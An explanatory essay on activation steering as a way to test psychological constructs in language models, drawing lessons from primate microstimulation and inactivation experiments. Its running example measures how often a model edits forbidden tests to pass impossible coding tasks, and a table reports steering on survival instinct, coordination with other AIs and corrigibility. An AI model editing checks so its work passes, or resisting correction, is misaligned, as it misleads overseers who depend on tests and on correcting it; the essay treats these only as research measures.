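# Activation steering as an experimental manipulation in the psychology of language models

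## What a steering experiment is and what it is meant to test

Activation steering changes what a language model does by altering the numbers it computes while it runs. A researcher adds a chosen pattern of numbers to the model's internal state, or removes one, without changing the trained model or the prompt. Engineers first wanted to use the technique to control models, for example by making them more truthful or less toxic. Researchers who study language models much as psychologists study people have since used it to test whether an inner state drives the model's behaviour. The state might be a trait such as sycophancy, an emotion concept such as calm, or a belief about being under test. Researchers change the state and observe what the model does, but it is hard to know what else the intervention changes.

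### Activations and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers. The list has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in many of the tests in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). The model starts with a stored list for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the list to compute an update, then adds the update to the list. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other tokens in the text, and a feed-forward network transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token, draws one token, appends it to the text and runs again.

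A model's activations are the lists of numbers it computes as it processes an input. Its weights are the fixed numbers learned in training. Steering changes only the activations, so the original model returns as soon as the researcher stops. Each layer reads from and adds to a running sum called the residual stream. A researcher can add numbers to this sum too, and later layers process them just as they process the output of earlier layers.

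A list of 1,600 numbers is also a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions. A direction in that space is a list of the same size, scaled to length one. Multiplying the activations and the direction entry by entry and summing the products gives how far the activations lie along the direction. For example, with two numbers instead of 1,600, activations of (2, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give (2 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.8) = 2. Additive steering changes this quantity by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations, and directional ablation changes it by removing whatever part of the activations lies along the direction. A direction that a researcher adds to change behaviour is called a steering vector.

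Many researchers expect a concept such as calm to correspond to a direction, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known illustration comes from older systems that assigned each word a vector. In these, "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", which suggested that one fixed step led from female to male. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) collects other precedents. A network trained only to predict the next token in product reviews developed a single unit that tracked sentiment, and researchers who edited the activations of a network playing the board game Othello changed its moves to fit the edited board. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, adopt a theoretical argument from earlier work that if a model's internal odds for a concept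 match the odds in its training data, all the directions that raise the concept's probability are parallel. Assuming that the odds match is a strong assumption, and Bigelow and colleagues say it is unclear precisely why steering works. Some evidence also counts against single directions for some concepts.

Researchers usually get a direction by subtraction. They collect texts that show the property and matched texts that do not, record the activations at one layer for both sets, average each set, and subtract the second average from the first. In principle, this cancels whatever the two sets share, but it leaves in every difference between them, including unintended ones.

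The method took this shape in 2023. Earlier work had moved image generators along directions, including one that made faces smile, and in 2022 Subramani and colleagues had found steering vectors for a language model by running a separate optimisation for each one. Turner and colleagues needed no optimisation. They ran the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other and added a multiple of the result during later runs. When they added a wedding vector at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it. Zou and colleagues proposed a wider programme, representation engineering, modelled on neuroscience that studies activity across populations of neurons instead of connections between individual neurons. Its two steps, "reading" a concept out of the activations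 and then "controlling" it, still organise the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025). A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, so at the end of 2023 Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the differences in activations over hundreds of multiple-choice questions, each paired with two answers that differed in one letter. (Many later papers cite this work as Rimsky and colleagues, using its first author's name at the time.) They steered Meta's Llama 2 Chat models on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and survival instinct. By the end of 2024 other groups had applied steering to refusal of harmful requests, to models' reasoning about other minds and to their representations of themselves.

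### The parts of the experiment

In psychology, a construct is a property that researchers infer rather than observe directly, such as anxiety or self-control. To test whether a construct drives a behaviour, they try to change the construct, measure the behaviour and compare the result with a control condition in which they leave the construct alone.

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a calm state makes a language model less likely to break rules. The researcher gives the model 200 programming tasks and forbids it to edit the tests that check its work, but writes the tests so that no honest solution can pass them. The construct is calm, meaning whatever inside the model plays the role that calm plays in people, whether or not the model feels anything. The manipulated variable is the amount of a "calm" direction in the activations, and the measured behaviour is the share of tasks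 in which the model edits the tests. As controls, the researcher runs the same tasks with no vector and with a random vector of the same size, since any large change to the activations might disturb the model. Steering has an advantage over experiments on people because every condition starts from the same model in the same state, whereas a psychologist must compare different people, or the same person on different days.

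The researcher could also tell the model to be calm. A prompt such as "You are calm and unhurried" may well reduce rule-breaking, but it leaves several explanations open. Calm characters in the training data may also be law-abiding, so the model may be continuing a role in which nobody edits the tests. The prompt can also hint at what the experimenter hopes to see, and the model may act accordingly, as human participants sometimes do when they guess the hypothesis. Or the model may write in a calm tone while the computation that determines whether it edits the tests stays the same.

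Adding a calm direction replaces the instruction, so both conditions use identical text, but it introduces other confounds. If the calm texts that supplied the direction were also more polite, slower in pace or more often about gardens, the vector contains those differences too. Steering can also make the model less capable. A steered model might break fewer rules because it is less able to do things like edit a test file so that a broken program passes. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger multiples of their vectors degraded the text, as judged by both human readers and an automated rater, so they kept to a modest range.

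They also crossed prompting with steering, which few early papers did. The table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat assigned to the answer showing each behaviour, over 50 held-out questions. The system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) asked for the behaviour, and the steering added the vector once, at layer 13.

| Behaviour | Neither | Prompt only | Steering only | Both |
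|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Myopic reward (preferring sooner rewards) | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

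In five of the seven rows, combining the prompt and the vector beat either alone, so the vector had an effect beyond the prompt's. For sycophancy, adding the vector slightly lowered the score, and subtracting it lowered the score further, to 0.56. The paper's sample answers, in which the steered model praises a diet of nothing but dessert, don't show this.

Bigelow and colleagues offer an account of why the two manipulations combine. They treat the model as holding a degree of belief in a concept, for instance that it is playing a psychopathic persona. Examples in the prompt supply evidence for the concept, and steering shifts the prior, the belief that the model starts from. On the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) the two contributions simply add:

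log-odds after reading the prompt = log prior odds + log strength of the evidence

They tested this account on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five sets of yes-or-no persona questions, varying the number of examples in the prompt and the strength of steering. The model's probabilities correlated at 0.98 with the account's predictions for steering strengths held out of the fit. If the account is right, a prompt and a vector change the same internal quantity in different ways, and an experimenter should be reassured when both have the same effect on behaviour. However, the prompts were lists of worked examples and the behaviour was a one-word answer, so it is still unknown whether "You are calm" and a calm vector would also act on the same quantity over a long programming task.

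### Causes and fat hands

"Calm lowers rule-breaking" is a causal claim. Under the interventionist theory of causation, X causes Y if changing X, and nothing else that affects Y, changes Y. In Woodward's (2007) version, at least one such change to X must change Y for some values of the other variables.

To test whether X causes Y, an intervention has to be "surgical", meaning that any change in Y must come through X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this with two examples. In the first, a barometer falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both, so an experimenter who sets the needle at random will not bring on any storms. In the second, an experimenter gives patients a drug that does nothing, and they recover anyway because receiving a treatment has a placebo effect. Giving the drug did lead to recovery, but not through any action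 of the drug itself.

Steering can test whether a model uses a property that is decodable, meaning that a simple readout can recover it from the activations, because decoding alone does not show this. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) seem to have found a decodable property that does not affect the model's behaviour. They studied the realization effect from behavioural economics, in which people gamble more after a loss that is still on paper and less after one they have settled. Across a range of models, prompts describing the two kinds of loss did change the size of the bets, but settled losses raised them, the reverse of the human pattern. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, a direction built from 756 matched pairs of prompts separated settled losses from paper losses in new prompts. Yet when Walsh and Barkett steered along it at five strengths, four positive and one negative,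 the median change in the bets was zero every time. The intervention may have been too weak to show an effect that exists, because steering only raised the share of "settled" answers from 14% to about 20% when they asked the model outright whether a loss was settled.

The placebo case is the more serious worry. Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed when it changes several things at once. The extra changes invalidate the inference only if one of them affects the behaviour by a route that does not pass through the construct. For example, the calm vector might also make the model more deferential, and deference might be what stops it editing the tests. If the vector increases deference independently of calm, the experiment has found an effect of deference, but if calm itself makes the model deferential, calm is still a cause.

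Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, argue that interventions on psychological states are typically fat-handed, meaning that they change other variables along with the target, because psychologists can reach such states only from outside, through instructions and other stimuli. Nobody knows how to make a person feel a loss of control without also changing motivation, attention or anxiety. Their main case is ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource. In the classic experiments, people who had resisted a plate of cookies did worse on a later puzzle. But resisting cookies may also annoy people or reduce their motivation, and either could lower their performance. Hundreds of studies seemed to support the theory until a replication across many laboratories in 2016 found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which is close to zero. A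 later test of one of the most popular depletion tasks, crossing out letters by complicated rules, found no sign that it affected self-control.

Steering lets a researcher change a model's activations directly, but it doesn't guarantee that only the intended psychological state changes. A vector meant to induce calm can change one direction at one layer and nothing else there, yet still be "fat-handed" (affecting more than calm), because the link between the direction and calm is a guess the experimenter made when choosing the texts used to derive it. Calm may also not be a single thing. *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (Eronen, 2024) distinguishes three problems within the psychiatric symptom "impaired concentration": a blank mind, intrusive thoughts and drifting off topic. Each may have its own causes and effects. "Calm" could similarly cover lack of urgency, evenness of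 tone and indifference to failure, and a direction averaged over many calm texts would mix all of them.

Eronen (2020), in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, adds that in human research nobody can reliably estimate how fat-handed a given manipulation was, because the measures of the other states it might have changed are poor. A steering researcher is better placed to do this, because they can ask the same model a thousand side questions under the same vector with little effort, and record every activation while it answers. These checks still detect only the side effects that somebody thought to look for.

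### What the experimenter has to settle

For the calm experiment the questions come in roughly this order, since a bad answer to an early one spoils the later ones.

1. Which texts supply the direction, and does adding it make the model calmer by some measure other than rule-breaking? Psychologists call that separate measure a manipulation check.
2. Should the experimenter add the direction or remove it? Adding tests whether more calm would change the behaviour, while removing tests whether the model was relying on calm already.
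3. How strong is the push? One dose can miss an effect or overshoot it, so rule-breaking needs measuring at several doses, each stated relative to the typical size of the activations at that layer.
4. Is the output still coherent, in the sense of sensible text that answers the prompt?
5. What else changed, and does a random vector of the same size change it too?
6. If rule-breaking stayed where it was, could this set-up have detected an effect at all?
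7. If a politeness vector lowers rule-breaking as well, are calm and politeness two constructs, or one direction under two names?
8. If everything works, has the experimenter learnt something about calm, or only about one vector in one model?

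## How brain stimulation experiments met the same problems

Neuroscientists faced most of these questions decades before anyone steered a language model. By the 1980s they had recorded from many neurons whose firing followed some property of what an animal saw, such as the direction an object was moving. They could decode the direction from the firing, but they did not know whether the animal relied on those neurons to judge the motion. To find out, they had to change the neurons' activity and watch what the animal did.

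In microstimulation, researchers pass a weak electric current through a fine electrode, which makes nearby neurons fire more. In inactivation, they silence neurons for hours with a drug, for fractions of a second with light, or permanently by destroying the tissue. Microstimulation resembles additive steering, and inactivation resembles directional ablation.

### Pushing a judgement with a weak current

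The classic experiments stimulated area MT, a patch of the monkey's visual cortex in which more than 90% of neurons fire more for motion in one direction than in the opposite one. Neighbouring neurons in MT prefer similar directions and form small columns. An electrode excites whatever lies near its tip, so a current confined to one column would strengthen the signal for one direction of motion.

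In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) trained rhesus monkeys to watch dots on a screen, some moving together and the rest at random, and report which way the group was moving. The monkey answered by looking towards one of two lights, and earned a drink if it was right. The task was harder when fewer dots moved together.

Before stimulating MT, Newsome and colleagues damaged it, using a toxin that destroyed 2 to 3 square millimetres of cortex. The next day, one monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction as well as before. It did as well as ever in the other half of its visual field, and it could still judge the orientation of a faint stationary grating, so the lesion hadn't simply made the animal ill or inattentive. But the researchers recognised that MT might only supply a general drive to another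 area, which carries the signals that determine the judgement. Damage to MT would then impair the judgement even if MT's own direction signals played no part in it.

Stimulation could close the gap, because a general drive should not favour one direction over its opposite. At 62 sites in three monkeys, the experimenters sent 10-microampere pulses through the electrode, 200 times a second, while the dots were visible on a random half of the trials. The current changed the monkey's judgements by a statistically significant amount at 30 sites, and at 29 of those it shifted them towards the stimulated neurons' preferred direction.

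The experimenters estimated that the current at one site had the same effect as making another 7.7% of the dots move in the neurons' preferred direction. At another site, the figure was 20.1%. This expresses the effect of an arbitrary amount of current as an amount of ordinary visual evidence. Researchers who steer language models could similarly measure how much prompting it takes to match the effect of a given vector.

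Newsome and colleagues also considered other explanations for the current's effect. The current probably did not just push the eyes towards one of the lights without affecting perception, because both the preferred direction and the eye movement that reported it differed from site to site. It also does not seem to have spread well beyond its column. In one monkey, two sites only a quarter of a millimetre apart preferred opposite directions, and stimulating them biased the animal's choices in opposite directions. The effect shrank greatly or vanished when they stimulated neurons that respond to a part of the visual field that did not contain the dots.

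They still conceded that they had mapped the columns only along the line of the electrode, and that in some experiments the current almost certainly reached columns they had not targeted. They also limited their conclusion, because they had chosen a display that suited MT and gave other mechanisms little useful information. The results therefore don't show that most motion perception depends on MT.

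Whether an image shows a face is harder to define than direction of motion, and closer to the constructs that people steer for. In *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) showed two monkeys images for 54 milliseconds, blurred by varying amounts of noise, and rewarded them for sorting the images into faces and non-faces. The non-faces included bodies seen from behind or with the face cut out, and the faces included masks and sculptures, so a monkey that had learnt to pick out living things instead of faces would have made mistakes.

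The experimenters stimulated 86 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, which is thought to be the last stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects. They had first scored how well the neurons at each site separated faces from other things, dividing the difference between the average responses by their typical spread. By this score, 31 sites were face-selective and 55 were not. Stimulation pushed the monkeys towards answering "face" at 19 of the 31 selective sites and at one of the other 55, which had only just missed the cut-off. It never pushed them towards "non-face".

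The effect was also larger at more selective sites. When the current arrived 50 to 100 milliseconds after the image, the correlation between a site's selectivity score and the size of the shift was 0.64. When it arrived in the first 50 milliseconds, before visual signals normally reach the area, the correlation was 0.15 and not significant. This comparison is a good control because the same current at the same site had little effect when it came too early. Monkeys with larger shifts also earned less juice, so it is hard to argue that they were trying to please the experimenter.

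For each site, Afraz and colleagues fitted the judgements with a model in which the current simply adds to the log-odds:

log-odds of answering "face" = α + βx + λ

Here x is the strength of the image (positive for faces, negative for non-faces), β is how much the judgement depends on the image, α is the animal's leaning when the image is pure noise, and λ is the current's contribution, which is zero when the current is off. Dividing λ by β gives the current's effect in units of image strength. The equation has the same form as Bigelow and colleagues' account of prompting and steering, with the image in place of the prompt's evidence and the current in place of the steering vector.

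The equation also distinguishes a shift in the monkeys' choices from a loss of sensitivity to the images. If the current had merely disrupted the neurons, sensitivity, measured by β, would have fallen. When Afraz and colleagues let β differ between stimulated and unstimulated trials, the model fitted no better. However, they used 50 microamperes, five times the current used in MT, and a stronger current reaches neurons further from the electrode and drives nearby ones harder. Consistent with this, the shift was much larger at sites whose neighbours, up to half a millimetre away, were also face-selective.

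Still, the monkeys could answer only "face" or "non-face", so their answers could not show whether stimulation changed their perception in other ways. *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, a later study of the same part of the brain, found that stimulation strongly distorted how macaques perceived faces. It had no effect on many other objects but did affect some, including apples, whose shape is consistent with a face, and cartoon houses. So these neurons encode a wider category than the experimenters' label "face" suggests. A researcher who builds a calm vector and scores answers only for calmness would likewise miss any other effects of the vector.

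### Silencing an area and seeing no effect

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) tested whether silencing the neurons that best predict an animal's decision has the greatest effect on that decision, as it should if decodability is a good guide to causation. They studied two areas in the same monkeys, MT and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). LIP neurons gradually raise or lower their firing as evidence for a choice comes in, much as one would expect if they were adding up that evidence.

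They first measured how closely each area tracked the monkey's choices, using a motion task like Newsome's. Their measure, choice probability, compares two trials with identical images on which the monkey made different choices. It is the chance that the neuron fired more on the trial that ended in its preferred choice, so 0.5 means that the neuron is uninformative. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so anyone using a probe to choose a target would have chosen LIP.

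The experimenters then injected muscimol, a drug that silences the cell bodies of neurons but spares fibres passing through. In MT, the monkeys' sensitivity to motion fell by 68.5% over six sessions, and it recovered when the experimenters moved the image out of the silenced part of the visual field. In LIP, sensitivity fell by 3.7% over 21 sessions, which was not statistically significant, and the monkeys' bias towards one side did not change. Taken at face value, the reported test statistic is compatible with anything from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 2%. Silencing LIP may therefore have had a small effect, but a much smaller one than silencing MT.

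The null result is persuasive because Katz and colleagues could show that their method worked:

- An array of electrodes next to the injection recorded the neurons going quiet in every session. That was the manipulation check.
- On the same days, the monkeys did a second task in which they saw two targets flash and later looked towards whichever they liked. With LIP silenced, they chose the target on the opposite side about 9% less often, and their eyes landed less accurately. This was a positive control (an intervention known to work, run to show that the experiment could have detected an effect).
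- The doses came from the very high end of the range that earlier studies had used. Within that range the effect did not grow with the dose, so more drug would probably have made no difference.
- Saline injections and sham sessions, in which the pump ran with no syringe attached, gave results much like the drug's.

The other worry was that other areas might have compensated while LIP was silent. The experimenters saw no sign of this within or across sessions. Performance also held up when they put both choice targets on the side that the silenced LIP handles, so that the LIP on the other side of the brain could help less. They could not rule out that other areas were doing the same computation in parallel all along, which would make LIP unnecessary in this task even if it normally contributes. They also knew which sessions used the drug and did not randomise the order.

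An earlier experiment had found that stimulating LIP did change monkeys' decisions about motion. Katz and colleagues replied that a current can travel along fibres in both directions and activate the areas that LIP connects to, so the effect need not have arisen in LIP. Adding activity to LIP and removing it had different results, and both results may be right. The decision signals in LIP might also be feedback, a copy of a decision that another area has made. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* describes a way to test for this by measuring choice probability before and after silencing the local neurons. Any decision signal that remains after the silencing must have come from elsewhere.

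An experiment can also miss a real effect because of when it measures. In optogenetics, experimenters use a gene to make neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, called an opsin, and then control those neurons with light. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) used this method to suppress small parts of MT, the area where silencing had impaired performance so much in Katz's experiment. The suppression biased the monkeys' judgements of direction and their confidence in those judgements, but only briefly. Anyone who started measuring after the bias had gone would have concluded that the suppressed neurons did not matter.

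### Silencing an area and disturbing another

Inactivation can also produce misleading positive results. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes several cases in which briefly silencing a forebrain area caused severe deficits, while animals that had permanently lost the area were unaffected or recovered within days. In one of these cases, silencing a forebrain region in songbirds impaired their behaviour because the sudden loss of its signals disrupted activity in an area further along the pathway. The behaviour returned once that downstream area had readjusted, although the silenced region had not recovered.

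An area is instructive if it supplies part of the content of a behaviour, and permissive if it only has to work normally so that other areas can supply that content. In the songbird case the region seems to have been permissive. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, which draws its lessons from the auditory cortex, reports an argument that recovery after a permanent lesion is the mark of a permissive area. But recovery alone can't show that an area is permissive, because a second area may have learnt to do its job. Newsome's monkeys had clearly been using MT, yet with daily practice they recovered from a small MT lesion within a week. When the experimenters destroyed all of MT on one side of another monkey's brain, part of the deficit was permanent. The evidence that MT is instructive comes from stimulation in the preferred direction.

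Eye movements provide an even clearer example of one brain region standing in for another. Stimulating either the frontal eye field, in the cortex, or the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, makes the eyes jump, and each has its own connection to the circuits that move them. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques in animals, reports that monkeys have only temporary difficulties after permanently losing one of the two regions, but lasting difficulties after losing both. An experimenter who destroyed only the frontal eye field and tested the animal much later would wrongly conclude that the region had nothing to do with eye movements.

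These readjustments can begin very quickly. In *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex*, experimenters silenced the motor cortex of monkeys with muscimol while the animals grasped objects. Neurons in the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, changed their activity in both halves of the brain as soon as the monkeys' movements became impaired. A comparison of an animal before and after such an injection therefore reflects changes elsewhere in the brain as well as at the injection site.

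Behaviour can also return to normal while the circuit stays changed, so normal behaviour is weak evidence that nothing inside has changed. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, birds permanently lost the use of many inhibitory neurons in an area that controls song. Their songs were severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then came back much as before. But two features of the area's activity stayed abnormal even in birds whose song had recovered, one of which was lower firing by single neurons when the birds were not singing.

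A more basic difficulty is that the experimenter has to choose how much to silence. Silencing too much also quiets neighbouring areas, which inflates the deficit, while silencing too little may spare enough of the area to sustain some of the behaviour, which hides the area's role.

### Light that warms the tissue

Optogenetics targets only the neurons that carry an opsin, and only while the light is on, which seemed to solve much of this. But the light also warms tissue, and neurons are sensitive to temperature. The review *Optophysiology* reports that commonly used illumination warms tissue by 0.2 to 2 °C, and cites an experiment in which light alone reduced firing in neurons that carried no opsin.

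The warming doesn't always change firing in the same direction. In *Optogenetic Modulation and Multi-Electrode Analysis of Cerebellar Networks In Vivo*, five seconds of light at 3 milliwatts reliably increased firing in cells that carried only a fluorescent marker. The experimenters estimated the warming at well below half a degree. In *Effects of Optogenetic Suppression of Cortical Input on Primate Thalamic Neuronal Activity*, monkeys without any opsin also showed changes in firing, mostly increases, under light weaker than other groups had used for inhibition. This surprised the experimenters, who suggested that recordings from single neurons pick up small temperature changes that a behavioural measure would miss.

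The control in an optogenetics experiment has to be an animal or piece of tissue that has no opsin and receives the same light in the same place. Omitting the light is not enough, because that also removes the heat it produces. Using an estimate of the light's effect from another part of the brain is risky, because the same kind of light suppresses some neurons and excites others. The equivalent control in steering is a random vector of the same size as the steering vector.

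Heating also makes dose-response results harder to interpret. According to *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates*, an opsin needs roughly 1 to 5 milliwatts of light per square millimetre to respond, but reaching neurons more than 3 millimetres deep would in theory require delivering 200 to 500. Temperature rises in proportion to the power, so heat alone could produce a larger effect at a higher dose. To show that the opsin is responsible, the dose-response curve has to be steeper than the curve from animals without the opsin.

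### How far the comparison goes

Steering has almost the same problem of spread as brain stimulation. A vector added at layer 13 can act through any later layer, just as a current in LIP may act through the areas LIP connects to. Dose is also a problem for both methods, but a stronger current activates additional neurons, whereas doubling a steering vector moves the activations further in the same direction. Later layers may not respond in proportion, though, so a larger vector can still produce a different kind of effect on the model's output.

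Electrical stimulation can also produce unnatural activity, because the current makes many neurons fire at once in a way that no image would. A large steering vector can similarly produce activations that no text would. Neuroscientists reduced this problem by combining a weak current with a real image. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of electrical stimulation of the visual cortex, explains that the artificial and visual signals should merge into a pattern closer to what the brain normally produces. Steering researchers can similarly add a small vector while the model reads a prompt that already gives some evidence for the construct, then check that the vector and the evidence trade off as the log-odds equation predicts.

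A model can compensate for an ablation within a single run. If two directions carry the same information, later layers may use the second after the researcher removes the first. The ablation would then have little effect, as with the two eye-movement areas.

In other respects, a researcher with a language model is much better off. Katz and colleagues had to compare sessions that were typically a day apart, and they ran 16 extra pairs of sessions without treatment to measure how much the monkeys varied from day to day. A model doesn't vary this way, so the researcher only has to hold constant or average out the random sampling of tokens. Katz and colleagues also had to use an array of electrodes at least a millimetre from the injection to estimate how far the drug had spread (about 2.5 millimetres in radius), whereas a steering researcher can record the vector's effect on every later activation.

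Finally, a model does not adapt between runs, so the effect of an intervention cannot fade with repetition as it can in an animal. But this also removes a useful test. In animals, recovery after a lasting lesion helped to show when suddenly silencing an area had only disrupted other areas. A model with an ablated direction is always like the songbird in the first minutes of inactivation, because its later layers receive input unlike any in training and have no time to readjust. A deficit after ablation could therefore mean that the model was using the direction, or that removing it disrupted later processing. Retraining the model without the direction might let it recover, but the researcher would then be studying a different model.

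Some adjustment can still happen within one long run, because the model reads its own earlier output. In the calm experiment, the steered model writes calm sentences in its first few steps. If the researcher switched the vector off halfway through a task, the calm tone might persist because those sentences would still be in the model's context.

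## Turning a construct into a direction and checking that it carries the construct

Before Newsome and colleagues stimulated a column of neurons in area MT with a current, they recorded from it to learn which direction of motion its neurons responded to most strongly. A steering researcher has no such column to find and has to use texts to build a direction for calm in the model's activation space.

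### Writing the contrast

The researcher first describes calm without mentioning rule-breaking, the behaviour under test. They might write that a calm model treats a setback as minor, doesn't rush and doesn't predict disaster. They then name a rival construct, a property such as politeness that calm texts tend to share and that could reduce rule-breaking by itself.

To separate calm from politeness, the researcher can write four sets of texts: calm and polite, calm and curt, agitated and polite, and agitated and curt. The calm vector is the model's average activation on the two calm sets minus its average on the two agitated sets. Most of the politeness cancels because both averages contain about the same amount. Grouping the same texts by politeness instead gives a politeness vector to test alongside the calm vector. This design does not remove confounds the researcher did not anticipate,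 such as sentence length.

In *Painless Activation Steering*, Cui and Chen (2025) built vectors automatically from multiple-choice tests and found that the best contrast depended on the kind of test. One method subtracted the average activations for questions the model had got wrong from the average for questions it had answered correctly, but those two sets also differ in difficulty and subject. Another method used only the questions the model had got wrong. It contrasted each question followed by the right answer with the same question followed by the model's wrong answer, so the question itself cancelled. Averaged over three models, the matched contrast gave the largest gain on ten tests of social bias (10.1 percentage points), while the unmatched one gave the largest gain on three tests of moral judgement (8.9 points). An engineer can use whichever works better, but a researcher testing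 a construct should prefer matched texts, because any of the differences between unmatched sets could have produced the gain.

### From texts to a vector

Subtracting the average for the agitated texts from the average for the calm ones gives the difference of means:

v = (1/m) Σ h(calm text) − (1/n) Σ h(agitated text)

Here h(x) is the list of activations for text x at one layer, m is the number of calm texts and n is the number of agitated ones. Dividing v by its length gives the direction.

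If the texts come in matched pairs, the researcher can check the vector before steering with it by computing the difference for each pair and seeing whether the differences point the same way. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Braun (2026) found that closer agreement among these differences predicts more reliable steering. Low agreement may also mean that calm is not a single construct, for instance if pairs about work deadlines give one direction and pairs about family quarrels give another.

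A text has one list of activations per token, so the researcher also has to decide which tokens to use. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, tested this choice on three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Their 20 targets included mentioning cats, sounding angry, refusing to answer and giving nonsensical answers. For each target, they took activations from different parts of the source text, built vectors from them by several standard methods and added every vector in the same way. A steered answer counted as a success only if it showed the target and was readable. The table gives the average success rates.

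| Source text | Final token only | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question, no answer | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Answer only | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The best source of activations was the final token of a prompt that asked for the target, just before the model began to answer, and the worst was answers that displayed the target. Ye and colleagues conclude that steering works best with activations from just before the model produces a behaviour, and less well with activations from text that already shows it.

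They tested this idea with 16 tasks that have one short answer, such as giving the opposite of a word. For "big", they compared the activations just before the answer with activations averaged over a text that already contained "small". Vectors from before the answer worked far better in all three models. This also suggests why averaging over a whole answer sometimes works for styles. In the middle of an angry answer, the model is still about to write more angry text, so some of those tokens also carry the useful signal.

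The final token also carries information unrelated to the target, such as the question and the format of the conversation. Ye and colleagues removed this by subtracting the activations for the same final question without the instruction and examples that came before it. With the difference of means, using this baseline instead of neutral prompts that ended in different questions raised success from 0.60 to 0.86 in Gemma 2 9B, from 0.35 to 0.55 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.58 to 0.73 in Qwen2.5 7B. A closer match also helped in Cui and Chen's bias tests.

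These results are harder to apply to inner states, because all 20 targets are visible in the text and the best prompts told the model to show them. A vector from "answer every question calmly" may carry the model's preparation to follow an instruction, or to perform a tone, along with any calm. Subtracting the same question without the instruction doesn't remove this confound, because only one side then has an instruction. The researcher could put an instruction on both sides, "answer calmly" against "answer urgently", or induce calm through the situation in the prompt, without any instruction. Ye and colleagues also note that an earlier comparison, on a few persona traits, reached a different conclusion about the best source, so it is worth building the vector from more than one source and seeing which passes the manipulation check.

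### Probes, features and trained vectors

The difference of means is the simplest way to get a direction from two sets of activations. The main alternatives optimise different objectives, and a direction that does well on one objective may do badly on another.

A probe is a classifier, usually of the form

probability that the text is calm = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to sort calm texts from agitated ones as accurately as possible, and the researcher then uses w as the steering direction. But good weights for sorting need not point along the property. Suppose that one activation equals calm plus some background noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The two kinds of text differ only in the first activation,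 so the difference of means points along (1, 0). Steering along the probe's weights would also push the second activation, which has nothing to do with calm. Brain-imaging researchers described this problem years before language models, in work on interpreting the weights of classifiers.

Sparse autoencoders start without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a dictionary of many thousands. Its training minimises

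(error in rebuilding the activations)² + λ × (number of features in use)

where λ sets how strongly training favours using few features. Nothing in this formula refers to calm. Somebody has to find out afterwards what each feature represents, usually by asking a language model to describe the texts that activate it, and a researcher who wants calm then searches the descriptions.

A feature's description is an unreliable guide to how it will steer the model. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions, and in each group only one feature steered the model's answer to a given prompt. For "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all seemed to be about blue, judging by the words they made more likely, but one of them wasn't specific to blue. The researchers chose these groups because they were confusing,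 so the examples don't show how often the problem arises.

A researcher can train a vector by collecting examples of the desired output and using gradient descent to adjust the vector until adding it makes those outputs as probable as possible. This optimises only the behaviour, so the vector may produce the behaviour without representing the construct. For example, a vector trained to make calm sentences more likely may change only the model's vocabulary. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) shows that many different vectors can have the same effect on behaviour, so successful steering can't identify which direction represents the construct.

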